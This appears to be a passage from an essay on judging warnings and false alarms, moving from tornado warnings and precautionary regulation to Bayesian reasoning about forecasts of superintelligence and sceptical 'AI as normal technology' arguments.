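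That study did not observe whether people took shelter. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a warning and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. But people did not seem to know their county's record. Almost two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no link between a county's actual false alarm record and people's behaviour, and people who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. The deaths are still good evidence that false alarms do harm, but nobody has shown exactly how.

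Unless forecasting improves, reducing false alarms means waiting for stronger evidence and missing more tornadoes. Brooks and Correia, in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, found that forecasters seem to have made this trade after 2011. False alarms became less common, and the share of tornadoes with advance warning fell from 70% in 2011 to 50% in 2016. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*) that reducing false alarms had merit. But he and Sutter estimated that making forecasters either slower or quicker to warn would not save lives overall.

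### Counting the warnings nobody remembers

The European Environment Agency has tried to count false alarms in health and environmental regulation. Its first collection of case studies, in 2001, covered only dangers that governments had ignored. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the agency had also looked for needless precautions but found no case strong enough to include. For a later volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts, and found 88 alleged false alarms. They accepted only four as real false alarms: the swine flu campaign, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and extra maize planting in 1971 for fear of a crop disease.

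Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the suspected danger did not exist. This strict rule excluded the claim that a common childhood vaccine causes autism, because no government restricted the vaccine, although the scare led British parents to refuse it. Of the 88 alleged false alarms they reviewed, about a third turned out to be real dangers, and another third were still uncertain. They conclude that "fear of false positives is misplaced", but their count supports only the narrower conclusion that critics of regulation often call something a false alarm without good evidence. It does not show what share of all warnings are false, because they started from a list of complaints.

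Collections of ignored experts have the opposite fault, since a warning gets into them by coming true. Working out how often warnings are right requires four numbers. In this invented example, 1,000 possible disasters are each given a deadline, and ten of them happen:

| | Disaster | No disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Someone warned | 8 hits | 190 false alarms |
| Nobody warned | 2 misses | 800 correct silences |

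An investigator who studied the ten disasters would find that an expert had predicted eight of them, much as Clarke noticed. But only eight of the 198 warnings were right, or 4%. The warnings were still useful, because a disaster was about 16 times as likely after a warning as after no warning. Nobody could learn this from the correct warnings alone, just as NASA's managers could not see the effect of cold by looking only at the flights with damage.

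To find out whether people dismiss true warnings unfairly, researchers would also need to know how listeners responded to the false ones. If listeners ignored seven of the eight true warnings and 180 of the 190 false ones, they were more likely to listen when a warning was true, even though the first figure looks unfair by itself. Researchers would also have to look for warnings that worked, because a warning that leads people to prevent a disaster can be counted as a false alarm.

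Nobody can look back on a warning of human extinction that came true, because nobody would have survived. Every such warning on record is therefore a false alarm, a danger people averted, or a question still open.

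## When doubting an early warning is reasonable

No warning of extinction can have a record of coming true, so people have to judge warnings about superintelligence some other way. Sceptics point out that changes on this scale are rare, that earlier predicted dates for the Singularity have passed, and that even successful inventions take decades to alter daily life. These are good reasons to doubt that the Singularity is a year or two away, but they don't by themselves justify ignoring the warning.

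### Rare events and frequent warnings

Williams calls the position he defends "responsible AI scepticism". A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving fast and does not assume that human thought depends on something no machine could copy. The sceptic doubts that AI will move rapidly from automating AI research to superintelligence to transforming the world. If someone gives each of these three steps a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones happen, the whole sequence has a 12.5% chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). AI could still do great harm without completing it.

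How unlikely the Singularity looks before one examines specific evidence depends on what one compares it with. Farming and industry are perhaps the only past changes as large, and two such changes in roughly 10,000 years suggest a chance of 0.2% per decade. That figure is surely too low, because it treats a decade in the Bronze Age as just as likely to produce AI as the present one. Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines* (2021), cites a report whose estimate is based instead on how long people had been trying to build transformative AI and how much they had invested in it. Its central estimate was an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Neither method accounts for what AI can now do.

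Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that an event is near. There is a 90% chance that people will warn about it if it is near, and a 30% chance if it is not. In 1,000 such situations, the event would be near in 50, and people would warn in 45 of those. They would also warn in 285 of the other 950. The event is therefore near in 45 of the 330 situations with a warning, or about 14%, so a warning nearly triples the probability but is still probably false.

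The chance that people would warn with nothing near may be higher than 30%, because somebody has predicted human-level AI in almost every decade since the 1950s. If it is 80%, a warning should raise the listener's estimate only from 5% to 5.6%. More warnings provide stronger evidence if they are independent. In the original example, a second warning from someone who had judged the evidence separately would raise the estimate from 14% to 32%, and a third would raise it to 59%. But AI forecasters study the same test results and read one another's posts, so the hundredth warning adds much less than the second.

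A listener can learn more by examining the evidence behind the warnings than by counting them. Williams examines that evidence and finds that recent progress and the record of forecasts about AI's abilities support the people he affectionately calls crazy.

### When a moving date is an excuse

A forecaster's date for AGI can keep moving back even if the forecast is sound, though some sceptics take this as proof that the forecaster was wrong. If the chance of AGI is a constant 5% each year, the expected wait is always 20 years, so the expected date moves back by a year for each year that passes without AGI. The chance of no AGI in 20 years is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so even a forecaster who had the odds exactly right would often seem to have failed.

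A long wait without AGI is still evidence against a high yearly chance of it. A listener might think the yearly chance is equally likely to be 5% or 0.5%. After 20 years without AGI, they should lower their probability that it is 5% from 50% to 28%, and after 60 years to about 6%. One missed date is therefore weak evidence, but several decades of missed dates are strong evidence, provided the chance was the same every year.

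The failed AI predictions of the 1960s are probably a poor guide to the 2020s, because AGI may need far more computing power than anyone had in 1965. Karnofsky noted in 2021 that machine-learning models had begun to approach the size of insect brains only in the previous decade or so. The early failures are still evidence about how reliable forecasters are, since many people at the time did not realise how much computing power they lacked.

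Forecasters can defend a missed date by saying the chance was the same every year only if that is what they predicted. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving within five years may just have been unlucky if it doesn't arrive, but if the forecasts were sound, three such misses in a row would have less than a 1% chance (0.2³). The defence also fails for people who derive a date from a trend. The hardware Moravec predicted arrived on schedule without humanlike abilities, which counted against his theory as well as his date. Forecasters are also making excuses if they explain each delay by a new obstacle but leave their estimate for the following years unchanged.

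### Inventions that work but spread slowly

Today's most influential sceptical argument does not require AI to stop improving. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they do expect profound effects. They think AI has to pass through several stages before it has them:

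1. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model.
2. Companies turn it into products that people can rely on.
3. People learn to use the products and change their habits.
4. Organisations and laws change to make full use of them.

Each stage is slowed by different things. For example, a driverless car has to encounter unusual situations on real roads before its makers can correct its mistakes, and many people do not want it tested around them. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, debate how much this need for real-world testing will slow AI down. The last stage can be even slower. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious to everyone.

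Earlier inventions support the argument. According to the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam power raised productivity noticeably only after 1830, more than fifty years after James Watt's engine went into commercial use. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with the electrification of factories. Owners who just replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came later, when engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

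People can also have access to AI without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Use of these models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, which shows how quickly a barrier to use can fall. AI companies' revenue has since grown faster than most forecasters expected, which is hard to reconcile with very slow adoption.

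Some people who expect AGI soon accept much of this argument. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives a 25% chance that AGI will be in wide use less than three years after it arrives, and a 50% chance that this will take ten years or more. But he also expects that other changes may have made the question obsolete by then.

The argument is weakest for AI companies, where a Singularity would probably begin. A company that wants AI to do its research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or regulators, and its staff are unusually keen to try new tools. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to AI that could improve itself. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic is evidence against that judgement. It is weaker evidence against their main claim that even self-improving AI would face external limits, such as the need for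 real-world data and permission to act.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn readers not to give up their thesis because of an impressive new model, or to adopt it because of a disappointing one. This is consistent, since their claims are about what happens after AI improves, but it also means that no mathematical proof by an AI, however famous, could refute them. To their credit, they say in a footnote that the thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. They expect that if they are wrong, they will be wrong about all of it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical essay, suggests that their view is popular because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it is as weak a criticism of their argument as the charge that forecasters of doom enjoy the attention.

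### Acting on a warning that is probably false

A listener who puts the probability of danger at 14% can correctly say that the warning is probably wrong. Whether to ignore it also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as it did with the swine flu vaccine. A precaution that costs *C* and would avoid a loss of *L* is worth taking when the probability of danger, *p*, is greater than *C*/*L*.

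If a precaution costs a tenth as much as the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking only when the danger is more than 10% likely. The listener in the earlier example should therefore refuse it before the warning, when they put the danger at 5%, and take it afterward, when they put it at 14%, even though they still think the danger probably isn't real. If the precaution would prevent only half the loss, the threshold rises to 20%, and the listener should refuse it even after the warning.

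People who seem to disagree about how likely the danger is may instead disagree about *C*. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because the likely harms would then be ones that earlier technologies also caused, such as inequality. A long halt to AI development could also delay medical discoveries. Anyone who counts only the money spent on a precaution leaves out these harms and will set the threshold for acting too low.

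The rule gives absurd results if *L* is infinite, because the threshold is then zero and any warning of extinction, however implausible, would justify any expense. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging. Sceptics are right to reject that reasoning, but precautions against a danger with a probability of 14%, or even 2%, do not depend on it. Homeowners routinely insure against fires that are much less likely.

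Some precautions are modest enough to appeal to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and to build resilience, meaning institutions' ability to cope with unforeseen harm. In 2025 they were drafting a joint statement with the AI 2027 team on where the two groups agreed. Better measurement is particularly useful because it can move *p* well above or below the threshold before anyone has to take drastic measures.

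Williams concedes that the alarmed are right about the direction of change. If progress is slower and more uneven than they expect, people will still want many of the same precautions, only later. But if a safeguard takes fifteen years to prepare, even someone who expects the danger in 2041 should start now.

Starting early can also waste effort, because the AI of 2041 may work quite differently from today's. A participant in an online discussion called *broad timelines* therefore argues for preparing mainly for early dates, when less will have changed. This is sensible advice, but it is not evidence that the early dates are right. People who spend years preparing for them may gradually forget that they chose them for their urgency.

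### Who is an expert on timing?

People without time to study a subject can ask what the experts think. This works well for climate change, because thousands of specialists have checked one another's work for decades. Karnofsky argues that no such field exists for forecasting when advanced AI will arrive. A good forecast draws on computer science, neuroscience, economics, history and probability, and no job or qualification covers them all. He compares the task to predicting an election, which differs from studying how governments and voters behave.

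Karnofsky doubts that people should rely on AI researchers alone to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. He compares this to asking companies that develop solar panels or extract oil to forecast climate change. AI researchers know part of the answer, but forecasting is a separate skill. Their survey answers support his doubt, since they moved by decades when the question changed. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, goes further and says that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. That is too strong, because people with a financial interest may be biased and still know more than anyone else, and company leaders' recent forecasts of AI progress were more accurate than superforecasters'.

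If nobody is an expert on timing, there is no expert date to defer to. The participant in *broad timelines* gives about a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years, and says that deferring to other experts makes this date only slightly later. But if there are no experts, the participant isn't one either, which weakens the case for believing this forecast. Averaging the views of several kinds of forecaster is probably safer than trusting any one of them, including oneself.

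Self-selection can skew surveys of AI researchers, and it can also skew opinion among specialists in AGI timing, even when everyone is honest. Suppose 1,000 people look into the idea that AGI is near, and 100 are convinced. Half of those 100 make it their career, as do 1% of the other 900. The specialists are then 50 believers and nine doubters. An outsider who asked them would find that about 85% believe AGI is near, although 90% of the people who looked into the idea were unconvinced.

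Karnofsky agrees that the discussion was "small, homogeneous, and insular" when he wrote, but he rejects the conclusion that people should wait for a mature field. His reasons are these:

- Building a field takes decades, and by then it may be too late to act.
- Experts who think the idea is silly will not bother to refute it until other people take it seriously, so acting on it is also the best way to find its flaws.
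- Anyone who always waits for a consensus can never be among the first to respond to something important.

His second reason holds only if critics get a real chance to change people's minds. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky then helped run, asked outside academics to review most of the reports behind his estimates. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a critique by outsiders, judged that credible experts had reviewed all but two of the reports. Karnofsky said that one of those two was the study of how past AI forecasts had fared, the subject sceptics rely on most. The debate has since become less insular. By September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had taken part in eight to ten moderated conversations with people who disagreed with them, and had publicly debated members of the AI 2027 team.

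The claims that people think need defending have also changed. In the first post of her newsletter, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalled a 2016 article that used 8,500 words to justify a chance of more than 10% that advanced AI would arrive by 2036. In 2026 many sceptics would accept that figure without argument. Someone who dismissed it in 2016 because most experts did would have had to change their mind when the experts did, without learning whether the original argument was good.

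### The expert who always says no

*Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (Alexander, 2022) describes a security guard in a building that burglars almost never visit. The noises he hears are almost always the wind, so he stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time but useless, because a rock with "there are no robbers" painted on it would do just as well. Alexander tells the same story about a doctor who reassures every patient and a futurist who says that no invention will change anything.

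His longest example is an island whose volcano has a 1-in-1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of the queen's experts study the lava and occasionally raise a false alarm. The others secretly consult a rock that reads "the volcano is not erupting". Because the queen punishes false alarms and promotes the confident experts, only followers of the rock remain after 500 years, when the volcano erupts and kills everyone.

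The queen could hardly have found them out in time, because an expert who always predicts a quiet year has a 96% chance of completing a 40-year career without a mistake. Suppose the lava always changes colour before an eruption, but also does so in 2% of quiet years. In 1,000 years with one eruption, there would be about 20 false alarms and one true one, so an honest expert who saw the change should put the chance of an eruption at about 5%. If an evacuation costs a thirtieth of what an eruption would destroy, the queen should order one after every alarm, even though about 20 of the 21 evacuations will be unnecessary and make her look foolish.

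Alexander worries most about false confidence. Someone who starts out 99.9% sure that a disaster won't happen may hear several experts agree and become 99.999% sure. If the experts all relied on the same rule of thumb, their agreement added no evidence, yet the listener now thinks the danger is a hundred times smaller than before. He suggests that experts may also keep to the rule because being wrong alone is more humiliating than being wrong together, the same motive that drives reputational herding.

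Readers of these stories know that the volcano is real, but listeners in 2026 do not know whether an intelligence explosion is possible, or how likely one is in any given year. *Rock is Strong*, Mowshowitz's reply to Alexander, adds that people who only want an answer that is almost always right can do well with a rock. Ignoring every claim of a revolutionary new battery, for example, saves time and does little harm. The rule becomes dangerous only when a rare miss would do more harm than all the false alarms together.

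Some sceptics do not doubt every new technology. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues the sceptical side on self-improving AI, but according to the blogger who published the article, he predicted the rise of solar power and batteries long before most people understood it. A sceptic who has expected some new technologies to succeed, or who can say in advance what would change their mind, deserves more attention than one who does neither. The same test applies to people who have announced every year that the Singularity is imminent.

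The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is a doubter who changed his mind. He had argued for a year and a half that AI's inability to learn as people do made it less useful at work, and early in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he now expected it by 2030, largely because of AI's progress in subjects where a computer can check the answers. He may be overreacting, but he was willing to revise his earlier doubt. He later discussed readers' objections in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), including one from a reader who used AI at work every day and had seen nothing like the change he described. That experience is good evidence about the reader's own job, but weak evidence about how fast AI is changing research at Anthropic.
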